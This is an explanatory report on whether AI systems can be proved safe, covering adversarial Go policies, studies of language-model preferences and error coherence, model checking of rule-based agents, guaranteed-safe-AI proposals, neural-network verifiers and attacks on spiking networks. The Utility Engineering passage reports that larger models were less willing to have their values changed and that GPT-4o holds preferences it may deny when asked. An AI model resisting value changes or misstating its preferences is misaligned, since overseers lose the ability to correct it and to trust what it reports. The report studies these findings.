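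For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, which is closer to the networks in language models. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the resulting program was just short of superhuman and still lost to the original ring attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it lost because it had practised against a single opponent that shared its blind spots. If so, other systems that train this way, including brain-like ones, could have similar weaknesses. The defences did make attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched more, so the results don't show that a secure Go program is impossible.

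### Do capable language models act coherently?

Experiments can test whether a language model, which has no written goal, behaves as if it had one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models for consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and pooled the answers.

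They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for wavering. The model's chance of preferring x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve. If x averages 1.5, y averages 0.5 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

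These fits became more accurate as models grew more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25 percent that coin flips would produce. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference it may deny when asked directly. In partial support of Omohundro, larger models were less willing to have their values changed, though they also tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion.

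The models' utilities were less closely linked to their behaviour. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied failures instead. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the errors into two parts:

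error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose a robot should stop at a mark, and on two attempts it stops 1 and 5 centimetres too far along. Its average miss is 3 centimetres, so bias² is 9. Each attempt is 2 centimetres from that average, so the variance is 4. Together they add up to 13, and variance is 31 percent of that total. The researchers call this share "error-incoherence". A machine that competently pursued the wrong goal would have an error-incoherence close to 0.

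The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance, partly because hard questions take longer. But when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were considerably more incoherent and about as accurate.

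Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but at least as incoherent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct goal before they could pursue it reliably.

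A model's incoherence can rise while its behaviour improves. If its bias² falls from 5 to 0.5 and its variance from 5 to 1.5, its incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent even though both kinds of error have fallen. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believe the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, bias will come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore only weak evidence against the kind of failure seen in CoinRun.

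The two studies seem to disagree about whether capable models are coherent because they measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers and pooled them, which removes much of the random variation. Hägele and colleagues measured that variation, over attempts that could take many steps. When they averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group. Agents usually can't average actions they take in the world, such as sending an email.

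A model could therefore have stable preferences and still act erratically. Suppose an agent always prefers a punctual delivery to a late one, but at each step has a 2 percent chance of making a random mistake it can't undo. It will complete about 36 percent of its fifty-step jobs without a mistake. Someone who knew its preferences perfectly could predict its answer to any question about deliveries, but would often be wrong about what happened to the parcel.

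## What can be proved about systems that reason from explicit goals and rules?

An agent that succeeds in thirty trial runs may still fail in the thirty-first. When people have written the agent's goals and rules, a computer can sometimes examine everything the agent could ever do and prove that a particular failure never occurs. The standard technique is model checking, which a puzzle with two jugs can illustrate.

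### Model checking with two jugs

An agent has a 3-litre jug, a 5-litre jug and a tap, and it must measure out 2 litres. It can fill a jug, empty a jug, or pour one jug into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. The state is the number of litres in each jug, written as a pair with the small jug first. The agent starts at (0, 0).

A model checker tries every possible move from every state it finds. The first move leads to (3, 0) or (0, 5), and the second adds (0, 3), (3, 5) and (3, 2). The search ends with 16 states found, when no move leads to a new one. The jugs could also hold eight other pairs of whole-number amounts, such as (1, 1), but the agent can never produce them because every move leaves at least one jug full or empty.

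With the full map of states, the checker can test claims about the agent. "The agent can reach the target" is true if at least one path leads to a state with 2 litres in a jug. Filling the large jug and pouring it into the small one leaves (3, 2), so the claim holds. "The agent always reaches the target" is false because it covers every path, and the agent might keep filling and emptying the small jug forever. The checker reports this loop as a counterexample, which shows the engineer how the agent can fail.

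An engineer might respond by forbidding the agent to return to any earlier state. This prevents loops, but the agent can now get stuck. Suppose it fills the small jug, pours it into the large one, tops up the large jug and fills the small jug again. Both jugs are now full, and emptying either would return the agent to an earlier state. If the engineer also forbids having both jugs full, every path leads to 2 litres in at most ten moves.

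A patient person could check all this on paper. Larger systems are harder to check because each yes-or-no fact added to a model can double its number of states, so ten more facts can multiply that number by 1,024.

### Cognitive architectures and the checker

*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues, 2026) also uses the jug puzzle. The researchers programmed it and two other toy tasks in both ACT-R and Soar, the two long-running frameworks for imitating human thought. They then translated the programs by hand into the input language of a model checker called nuXmv. The paper's introduction describes analysing the models with nuXmv, but its analysis section makes clear that the researchers ran no automated verification. They found that the translation is possible, but that doing it by hand is tedious and error-prone.

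Their ACT-R program rejects any move that would leave both jugs empty, leave both full or repeat a previous state. They warn that it may still loop, but whether it can depends on how many past states it stores. If it stores every state since the start, it is the repaired agent described above, which always succeeds. If it stores only the state it has just left, it can start with the small jug full, pour that into the large jug, refill the small one, empty the large one and be back where it started, without breaking a rule. A model checker would show almost instantly whether the program can loop.

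In the simplest of the three tasks, an agent that is hungry, thirsty or both has to eat and drink until it is neither, and eating comes first. The agent clearly stops after at most two actions. In the ACT-R version, it eats first because the rule for eating has a higher utility score than the rule for drinking. ACT-R can also adjust these scores by learning, but the translation left that out. The proof that the agent stops would still hold if learning were included, since the agent stops whichever it does first, but a proof that it eats before it drinks might not.

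The translation also omitted Soar's chunking, a mechanism by which Soar learns new rules, and the random element in ACT-R's memory retrieval. These omissions matter most for the third task, which concerns memory. People take longer to recognise a sentence such as "A hippie is in the park" if they have learned many other facts about hippies or parks. The ACT-R program reproduces this delay by spreading activation among its memories. The translation leaves out activation too, so a proof about the translated program would not cover the delay that the original program was written to explain.

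Ganeriwala and colleagues cite 2019 work in which Langenfeld and co-authors translated ACT-R models into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. This let them check the models automatically for deadlocks and faulty rules.

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) ran the model checker nuXmv on a Soar agent that acts as co-pilot to a human in a simulated air taxi. Soar's rules are already close to the form a checker needs. The take-off rule, for instance, applies when the aircraft is in its take-off phase, in vertical flight mode, with the throttle below 0.9. The team wrote a program to translate such rules for nuXmv, then ran 24 queries about a faulty position sensor and 26 about an aborted landing.

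Together, the proofs and simulations exposed nine mistakes. One set of conditions covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, which let the throttle run past its maximum. The agent would also recommend switching to another sensor without checking that the other sensor worked. Two of the mistakes were in the translation, and mistakes there can make the proofs unreliable. A wrongly declared variable caused the checker to confirm properties that should have failed, and the team noticed only because the proofs came too easily.

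The proofs also relied on a description of the aircraft, including how its altitude depends on the throttle. When the team removed that description, the checker produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. These counterexamples showed how much the proofs depended on the description, and did not reveal any fault in the agent.

The 2021 agent didn't learn. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that learns when a pilot wants to hear about sensor errors. This version never alerts the pilot to a normal error and always does for a dangerous one. For errors in between, it learns from whether the pilot accepts or rejects its alerts.

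The researchers specified what the agent and the pilot each commit to doing, and used software to derive properties of the pair. One property was that an unreliable sensor stays in use only if the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor has just failed, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. When they allowed the pilot to stay silent, both this property and the requirement that the pilot respond failed. In the software's two-step counterexample, the aircraft navigates by an unreliable sensor although a reliable one was available. This accident is plausible, and whether the model allows it depends on what is assumed about the pilot.

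These proofs do not model the learning itself. The team trained the agent with a scripted pilot, then tested its learned behavior only in simulation. But the design limits the damage a badly trained agent could do. Learning affects only the middle range, so if the code meets its written requirements, a dangerous error triggers an alert whatever the agent has learned.

Resembling the mind does not in itself make a design impossible to prove things about. ACT-R and Soar are brain-like, but they have written rules, as the jug example does, so a checker can follow each rule to its consequences. Proof is harder for noisy recall and learned preferences, the parts least like ordinary programs. Neural networks have no such list of rules, so they need different methods.

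### Proving what an agent will choose

Belief-desire-intention agents have received more of this attention than cognitive architectures have. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it is actually pursuing. The scheme comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan, so it too is partly based on the human mind. In most of these agents, a programmer writes the plans in advance and gives each one conditions for its use. One plan for the hospital robot might apply when it has the goal of delivering a parcel and believes the main corridor is clear. The agent picks a plan whose conditions hold. It has explicit goals, but it usually doesn't calculate expected utilities.

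In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues checked several of these agents with a tool called AJPF. It runs the agent's own program on a special version of the Java virtual machine that can go back to each choice and try the alternatives. No one has to translate the program first, so errors like the one that misled the co-pilot team are less likely. The checking is slow, but *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that it happens before the agent is deployed and so doesn't slow it down in use.

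One of the agents was a robot searching a grid of nine squares for a person buried in rubble. The checker didn't simulate any rubble. Whenever the robot consulted its sensors, the checker explored both possibilities, that it saw a person and that it didn't. In this way Dennis and colleagues proved:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The box means "at every moment", B means "the robot believes", the arrow means "implies" and ∨ means "or". So whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty.

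To prove that the robot really finds somebody, the researchers had to add three assumptions: the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always in the square it believes it is in, and the person stays still. The proof fails without the third assumption, because someone who crawls from an unsearched square into a searched one might never share a square with the robot.

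Dennis and colleagues deliberately prove only that the agent never believes something bad is happening, or never takes an action it believes to be unsafe. Engineers would like to prove that nothing bad ever happens, but that would require an accurate model of the world, which Dennis and colleagues think nobody can supply. The model's assumptions would also be hidden deep in code that few people read. If the assumptions are instead stated as separate conditions, anyone using the proof can see and dispute them.

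This is enough for some purposes. If the agent replaces a human operator, people may mainly want to know whether it would decide sensibly on the information it had. A hospital has more reason to care whether that information is accurate. Suppose engineers prove that the robot never enters a corridor it believes is occupied. If people are in the corridor on 200 of its approaches a day, and its sensors miss them one time in 1,000, it will drive into an occupied corridor about once every five days, even though the proof is correct.

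Combining separate proofs can close part of the gap. Another research team had already proved that cars won't collide if they keep a distance calculated from their speeds, braking power and reaction time. Dennis and colleagues wrote a cruise-control agent and proved that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two proofs cover both the agent's decisions and the car's driving, provided that the car measures the distance correctly and the agent's belief matches the measurement.

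The method's limits of scale showed up with a satellite agent that had to take its place in a formation:

| What could go wrong | States | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No thruster fails | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One particular thruster fails | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of three thrusters fails | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

The rows aren't quite comparable because they report proofs of different claims. With three unreliable thrusters, the researchers proved only that the satellite eventually believes either that it is holding position or that a thruster is broken. With one unreliable thruster, they proved that it ends up believing it is holding position, assuming that repairs work. They wanted to prove the same with three, but the calculation became too large to finish in a reasonable time. The timings come from a laptop from about 2013. A modern computer would be faster,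 but each additional part that can break still multiplies the number of cases to check.

Even so, the checker found mistakes that simulations and tests on physical model satellites had missed. The agent had no suitable plan for a thruster that broke after it had already abandoned a manoeuvre, or for one that failed again after a successful repair. Testers seldom try such sequences. A checker tries them all, including some that look absurd, such as a driver who brakes and accelerates at once. (A faulty sensor could report exactly that.)

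A verified agent can also supervise a machine that is harder to analyse. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), the developers used AJPF to verify a belief-desire-intention agent that serves as the safety function of an autonomous robot. Engineers could put a similar agent between a language model and its tools, with rules about which actions to let through. Their proof would cover those rules, but not how the language model chooses what to propose or whether the supervising agent interprets the proposal correctly. The supervisor also has to stay as it was when they verified it. In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues assume that an agent generally needs verifying again once its plans change.

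### Guaranteed safe AI

Each of these results proves that a system's behaviour will satisfy certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out this general form in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A verified system can still go wrong if the assumptions are false or the requirements are badly chosen. Their example of a bad requirement is that a robot vacuum cleaner should clean up as much dirt as possible, which it could do by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

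Russell and colleagues argue that nobody can prove a requirement is the right one, because the proof would need a second formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. They note that programmers often find it harder to write a correct specification than to write correct code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and others, proposes a research programme to build AI systems that come with proofs about their effects on the world. Dennis and colleagues had deliberately avoided promising such proofs. The guarantee needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification. Other people can then check the proof.

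The proof can be about a particular plan the AI has produced. The AI itself may then be a neural network that nobody understands, so it matters less which design is easier to understand. The proof still depends on the world model and the specification, and someone has to be able to understand those.

The hospital robot shows what this involves. Let the specification be that the robot never comes within half a metre of a person while it is moving. It travels at 1 metre per second, takes half a second to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 1.5 seconds to stop and covers 1 metre in that time. The world model allows people to walk at up to 2 metres per second, so someone coming the other way covers 3 metres before the robot has stopped. The robot must therefore start braking when the person is at least this far away:

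1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5 metres

With that rule and working sensors, the proof is simple and correct. But if a child runs down the corridor at 4 metres per second, the child covers 6 metres while the robot is stopping, and the robot hits the child.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think this sort of failure is typical. Andrew Dickson's 2024 LessWrong essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued that proofs apply to symbols, and that for the threats people worry about most, nobody has models or measurements good enough to make a proof hold in the physical world. A corridor is about as easy to model as any physical setting. Verifying an AI that designs drugs would require a model of the human body, and verifying one that persuades people would require a model of their minds.

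Writing the specification is also hard. A rule that a robot must never come near anybody while moving would allow it to park across the door of an emergency ward. Engineers can add rules about doors, fire exits and patients who trip over stationary robots, but each rule covers only a problem that someone has thought of.

Supporters reply that a world model needn't be exact if its errors are on the safe side. The engineers could assume that people run at 4 metres per second, which would raise the braking distance to 7.5 metres, but the robot might then never reach its destination in a busy corridor. Supporters add that the model can attach probabilities to unknowns, so that the guarantee becomes an upper limit on the chance of harm, and that a monitor can switch to a safe fallback when events diverge from the model. The robot's fallback is to stop, which helps if the monitor detects the child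 early enough. An AI that has already sent a message or released a drug design has no comparable fallback.

Supporters reply that a specification doesn't have to define everything people value, only the harms they want to exclude. AI could help draft the rules for people to review. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* suggests translating formal properties into ordinary language so that people without mathematical training can check that they match what was wanted. This would help a nurse notice a missing rule about doors, but only if it occurred to her that the rules should cover them.

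The replies are strongest for machines with a narrow job, known physics and a safe way to stop. They are much weaker for a general-purpose agent, since no one can list in advance the parts of the world it might affect. AI that is good at mathematics makes little difference. It can take over finding proofs, and a simple program can check them whoever wrote them, but even a correct proof doesn't guarantee safety if it assumes people move at walking speed and a child runs.

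In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop this approach under Dalrymple's direction. The original plan was to develop a shared mathematical language for world models and specifications, train AI to work with it, and test the results in fields such as electricity supply. A power grid is a sensible place to begin because engineers already have good equations for it and can say fairly precisely what counts as a failure. But success there would do little to answer Dickson's objection, which is about bodies, minds and everything else that has no such equations.

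## What can be proved about neural and spiking networks?

A trained neural network is defined by exact equations, so anyone who has its weights can calculate its output for any single input. But a proof has to cover every input in some range. Both brain-like and goal-directed designs need such proofs, because brain-like learners consist largely of networks and a planner like LeCun's uses a network to predict what its actions will do.

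### Bounding what a network can output

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. Here is a network with two of them, whose inputs a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1:

y = relu(a − b) + relu(b − a)

Bound propagation finds an upper limit on y by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, relu(a − b) lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of relu(b − a), so y is at most 2.

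That bound is correct but loose. The true maximum is 1, because a − b and b − a can't both be positive. Simple ranges miss this because they treat the two units as independent.

Splitting the inputs into two cases recovers the bound that y is at most 1. If a ≥ b, then relu(b − a) is 0 and y = a − b, which is at most 1. If a < b, then relu(a − b) is 0 and y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

Better bounds can sometimes make the split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using this line for both units gives:

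y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines, unlike the ranges, record how each unit depends on a and b. But if relu(a + b − 1) replaces relu(b − a), the lines give a bound of 1.5, although the true maximum is still 1. A verifier that uses these lines then has to split on both units to prove the maximum is 1.

Each unit that needs splitting can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10^90 on-off combinations, so a practical verifier splits only where its bounds are too loose and drops a case as soon as the bounds settle it.

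### How far the verifiers get

Researchers compare these tools in an annual contest. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property the network's outputs should have and a time limit, often a minute or two. A tool can prove the property, find an input that violates it, or fail to do either.

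The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A Stony Brook University team came close with 3,108, using a tool it had created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent.

| What the network does | Parameters | Property to check | Solved by the winner |
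| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | Suitable advice in specified encounters | 100% |
| Certifies that a controller is safe | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state within set limits | 100% |
| Generates images of a car at a chosen distance | 500,000 to 68 million | The car appears at about that distance | 95% |
| Sorts photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Slight changes to the pixels don't change the class | 80% |

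The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five of their inputs vary, while all 3,072 of the photograph sorters' inputs can vary at once.

The percentages also depend on how the problems were chosen. The proposers of the photograph problems removed those that a basic method could solve. Another set contains 60 problems about image classifiers trained in a way meant to make proofs easier, and its proposer deliberately included many hard ones. The winner solved 38 of the 60. α,β-CROWN had run out of time on only 5 percent of the 60,000 problems from which those 60 were chosen, with a limit of about 17 minutes per problem.

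Training a network to be verifiable makes it less accurate. One of those classifiers, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, is right about 57 percent of the time. α,β-CROWN can prove for only 35 percent of the pictures that the answer is right and stays right if every pixel changes by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels.

Suppose engineers prove something similar about the hospital robot's person detector. Their theorem would cover one photograph of one patient and every image that differs from it by a few brightness levels, but not a new patient the robot meets tomorrow. To cover new patients, they would need a formula that picks out all the images with a person in them, and if anyone could write one, the robot wouldn't need a network to recognise people. Controllers are easier to specify because their inputs are quantities such as speed and distance. Engineers can state what should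 happen for every combination of these, so the safety certificates in the table can cover a whole space of states.

Language models are much further beyond what verifiers can handle. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading language model, and some of the problems set for it let only a single pixel vary. The contest also includes two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, but their designers shrank them to fewer than 77,000 parameters to make verification more feasible.

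In one set of problems that does concern chatbots, a small network recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each question into a list of numbers, and the researchers draw a box around the lists for several rewordings of the same question. The verifier tries to prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which could turn another rewording into a list outside the box.

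### What the hardness results mean now

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and one of the contest's own test sets shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses 3-SAT, a classic logic problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three parts. One clause might be "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test it:

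relu(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

This equals 1 if the choice breaks the clause and 0 if it satisfies it. A network with one such unit per clause can add up the results, and a few more units can rule out in-between values such as 0.5. The total can reach 0 only if some choice satisfies every clause. A verifier that could quickly decide, for any given ReLU network, whether it can produce a given output could therefore also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class called NP. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows whether this is possible, which is the P versus NP question.

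Until October 2026, researchers often made a stronger claim by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. Because the network above has one input per variable, the hypothesis implied that verifying ReLU networks would take time exponential in the number of inputs in the worst case. OpenAI's AI then refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported.

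Refuting the exponential time hypothesis would not affect the NP-completeness result, which doesn't depend on it. It also wouldn't imply a polynomial-time algorithm, because many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. For n = 100, a method that takes 2^√n steps needs about a thousand and one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30, yet neither is polynomial. A refutation would guarantee only that the exponent in the running time for 3-SAT can grow more slowly than the number of variables, n, which may save little at practical sizes. Nor would it automatically produce a faster verifier, because translating a network into 3-SAT can take far more variables than the network has units.

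Both results concern the worst case, so engineers can draw only limited conclusions from them. For example, the contest's winner solved every collision-avoidance problem, even though those networks have 300 units each.

### Why spikes make proofs harder

A ReLU's output changes gradually with its input. A spiking unit either fires or doesn't, and a tiny difference in input can decide which.

Suppose a unit keeps half its charge at each step, adds its new input and fires when the charge reaches 1. With an input of 0.51 per step, its charge goes 0.51, 0.765, 0.893, 0.956, 0.988 and 1.004, so it fires at step 6. With an input of 0.49, the charge rises towards 0.98 and the unit never fires.

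Now suppose the input could be anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51. Using simple bounds, a verifier can place the charge at step 5 between 0.949 and 0.988, a range about 0.04 wide. At step 6, the unit may or may not fire. If it fires, its charge resets to zero and climbs back to about 0.5 at step 7. If it doesn't, the charge at step 7 may be as high as 1.01. The range at step 7 has to cover both cases, so it is 0.52 wide. The verifier can avoid this by treating the two cases separately, but it may have to split again for every unit at every step.

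Memory causes a second difficulty. A spiking network's response depends on the charge left over from earlier inputs, whereas an ordinary image classifier processes each picture independently. Twenty units with ten possible charge levels each have 10^20 joint states. A model checker that visited a billion states per second would take about 3,000 years to visit them all. Many of those states may be unreachable, but the checker would have to determine which ones.

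### Proofs about small spiking circuits

The first of these methods used timed automata, the state machines with clocks that were also applied to ACT-R. Elisabetta De Maria and co-authors modelled leaky integrate-and-fire neurons this way and used a model checker to verify that a neuron fires regularly under constant input and that simultaneous inputs add up. They also implemented learning by adjusting the connections whenever the model checker found a counterexample. Later work applied formal methods to small standard circuits, aiming to assemble larger networks from verified pieces.

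Real neurons are noisy, so newer models give each level of charge a probability of firing. Yao, De Maria and De Simone (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification*, add the rest period after a spike, during which a neuron at first can't fire and then fires less readily. They used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, on a single neuron and two small circuits. For a circuit in which two neurons inhibit each other, PRISM took under half a second to calculate that, with probability 1, the first neuron keeps firing forever and the second eventually stops permanently.

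The contracts in the title of Yao and colleagues' paper are meant to let such results scale. A contract would guarantee something about a circuit's output if an assumption about its input holds. For example, it might guarantee that the circuit spikes within 5 steps if its input spikes at least every 10. If one circuit's guarantee satisfies the next circuit's assumption, engineers can join the two without checking all their joint states. This is mostly a plan for now, as Yao and colleagues call their work preliminary and write each requirement directly in the model checker's logic.

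Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, cut down the number of states instead. Their tool, CogSpike, rounds connection weights between −100 and 100 to whole numbers between −3 and 3. These are the numbers of reachable states when neurons are connected in a chain:

| Neurons | Exact weights, with rest periods | Exact weights, no rest periods | Rounded weights |
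| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 246 | 23 | 11 |
| 3 | 13,180 | 275 | 28 |
| 4 | 362,289 | 6,917 | 88 |

With 2 gigabytes of memory, the checker is estimated to handle a chain of about four neurons in the detailed model, or eight after rounding. With rounding and no rest periods, it can handle more than ten. More memory would add only a few neurons, far short of the more than 100,000 in a fruit fly's brain.

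Rounding also means that the proof applies to a network that can behave differently from the original. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 80 receives one spike through a connection of weight 80. The original neuron fires, but in the rounded version the weight becomes 2 and the threshold, which CogSpike always rounds up, becomes 3, so the neuron stays silent. The opposite error happens when a neuron with a threshold of 120 receives spikes through two connections of weight 50. The original neuron stays silent, but the rounded weights add up to 4, which equals the rounded threshold, so the rounded neuron fires.

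Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such disagreements can occur only when the total input is near the threshold. For a neuron with two inputs, "near" means from about 33 below the threshold to 67 above it, which is a wide band given that a single connection has a weight of at most 100. Finer rounding narrows the band, but rounding finely enough to remove it would bring back all the states that CogSpike was built to avoid. A rounded neuron that is below its threshold and receives no further input is guaranteed, without exception, never to fire. This is useful for proving that the losing neuron in a competition stays silent, but much less useful for proving that a robot brakes in time.

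### Robustness, proved on average and attacked in particular

Larger spiking networks mostly classify images, sounds or gestures, and researchers usually ask whether a small change to the input can change the answer. To find out, some have adapted bound propagation to spiking networks, as well as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how often the network gives each answer. Others translate the neurons' behaviour into a logic or optimisation problem and use a solver to search for a counterexample.

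Most of the evidence about the bigger networks comes from attacks. Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues (2025) tested networks of 11 to 28 layers this way in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*. An attacker normally follows the slope of the network's error to find a harmful change to the input, but a spike is a jump with no useful slope, so the attacker substitutes a smooth curve. A badly chosen curve makes the attack fail and the network look safer than it is. Schmolli and colleagues therefore tried several curves on each input, stopping if one worked. A network that survives this has passed a demanding test, though a better attack might still succeed.

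A theorem by Araya, Datres and Kutyniok (2025), in *Random Spiking Neural Networks Are Stable and Spectrally Simple*, seems more reassuring. It covers wide spiking networks with random weights and inputs that are each either −1 or 1. When the number of inputs, n, is large, flipping up to roughly √n of them very probably leaves the network's answer unchanged. With 10,000 inputs, that would be about 100 flips.

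For a single neuron shown the same input at every step, the probability that its output at step t changes is at most

C(1 + θ) t² √ν

where θ is the firing threshold, ν is the fraction of inputs flipped and C is a constant. The t² weakens the guarantee quickly. At step 10 the limit is 100 times what it was at step 1. If √n inputs flip, √ν shrinks only as the fourth root of n, so making up for that factor of 100 would take 100 million times as many inputs. Araya and colleagues suspect that part of this comes from their method of proof. They also assume that charge doesn't leak away, and their theorem covers networks before training. In their experiments, training tended to make networks more stable on average.

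Timing attacks on spiking networks show that average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the timing of spikes without adding or removing any. They tested the attack on hand gestures recorded by an event camera, which reports changes in brightness as separate spikes. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time while moving fewer than 2 percent of the spikes. Counting spikes would not detect the attack. It is also physically plausible, because real sensors get their timings slightly wrong.

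The theorem and the attack are compatible because they choose the change to the input differently. Araya and colleagues fix the change before drawing the weights at random, whereas Yu and colleagues let an attacker who has the trained weights search for the most harmful change. If each of 7,000 possible changes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of altering the answer, any one of them is probably harmless, but an attacker who can try them all will find about seven that work.

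Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, tested every possible change of one very small kind on a network with 3.3 million parameters that recognises spoken commands. Dikmen took 100 recordings and moved one unit of input at a time to the neighbouring 5-millisecond slot, which produced 725,070 altered recordings. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 84.00 to 84.54 percent. But the network misclassified at least one altered version of each of 13 recordings, out of the 84 it had originally classified correctly. Five recordings accounted for 93 percent of the harmful moves.

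For the other 71 recordings, no single move of this kind changes the network's answer from right to wrong, which gives Dikmen something close to a proof. Exhaustive checking works here on a network far too large for CogSpike because it uses only the network's answers and doesn't explore its internal states. But it soon becomes impractical as more spikes move. Each recording has about 7,000 single moves but some 26 million pairs, and a sensor with unsteady timing would shift far more than two spikes.

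### From the ideal network to the chip

Dikmen's network also gave different answers for identical recordings. The order in which the software processed a batch of recordings changed 531 labels, because recordings in the same batch influenced one another. Dikmen fixed that software fault, but about one label in a thousand still differed when the same altered recordings ran on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor.

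Those machines are digital and carry out nearly the same arithmetic. Analogue neuromorphic chips represent charge and connection strength by physical quantities such as voltage or resistance, which vary slightly from chip to chip because of manufacturing differences. Suppose that on one chip, the unit that fires at step 6 keeps 48 percent of its charge instead of 50. With an input of 0.51, its charge now levels off at 0.98 and it never fires. The theorem that the ideal unit fires by step 6 is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this chip.

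In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) warn that tiny differences in weights can change how a whole neuromorphic network behaves. They conclude that auditors will find such systems harder to freeze, copy and inspect than conventional ones.

Engineers can respond by proving a result for every chip within a tolerance. Suppose they know that a unit always keeps at least 45 percent of its charge at each step and that its threshold is never above 1.05. Then an input of 0.6 or more makes it fire by step 5 on any such chip, because even in the worst case its charge reaches 1.07 by then. This theorem is weaker and no longer covers an input of 0.51. Somebody also has to measure the tolerances and show that they still hold when the chip is hot or old. In a large network, thousands of values are slightly uncertain instead of fixed, so the verifier has to work with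 much looser bounds.

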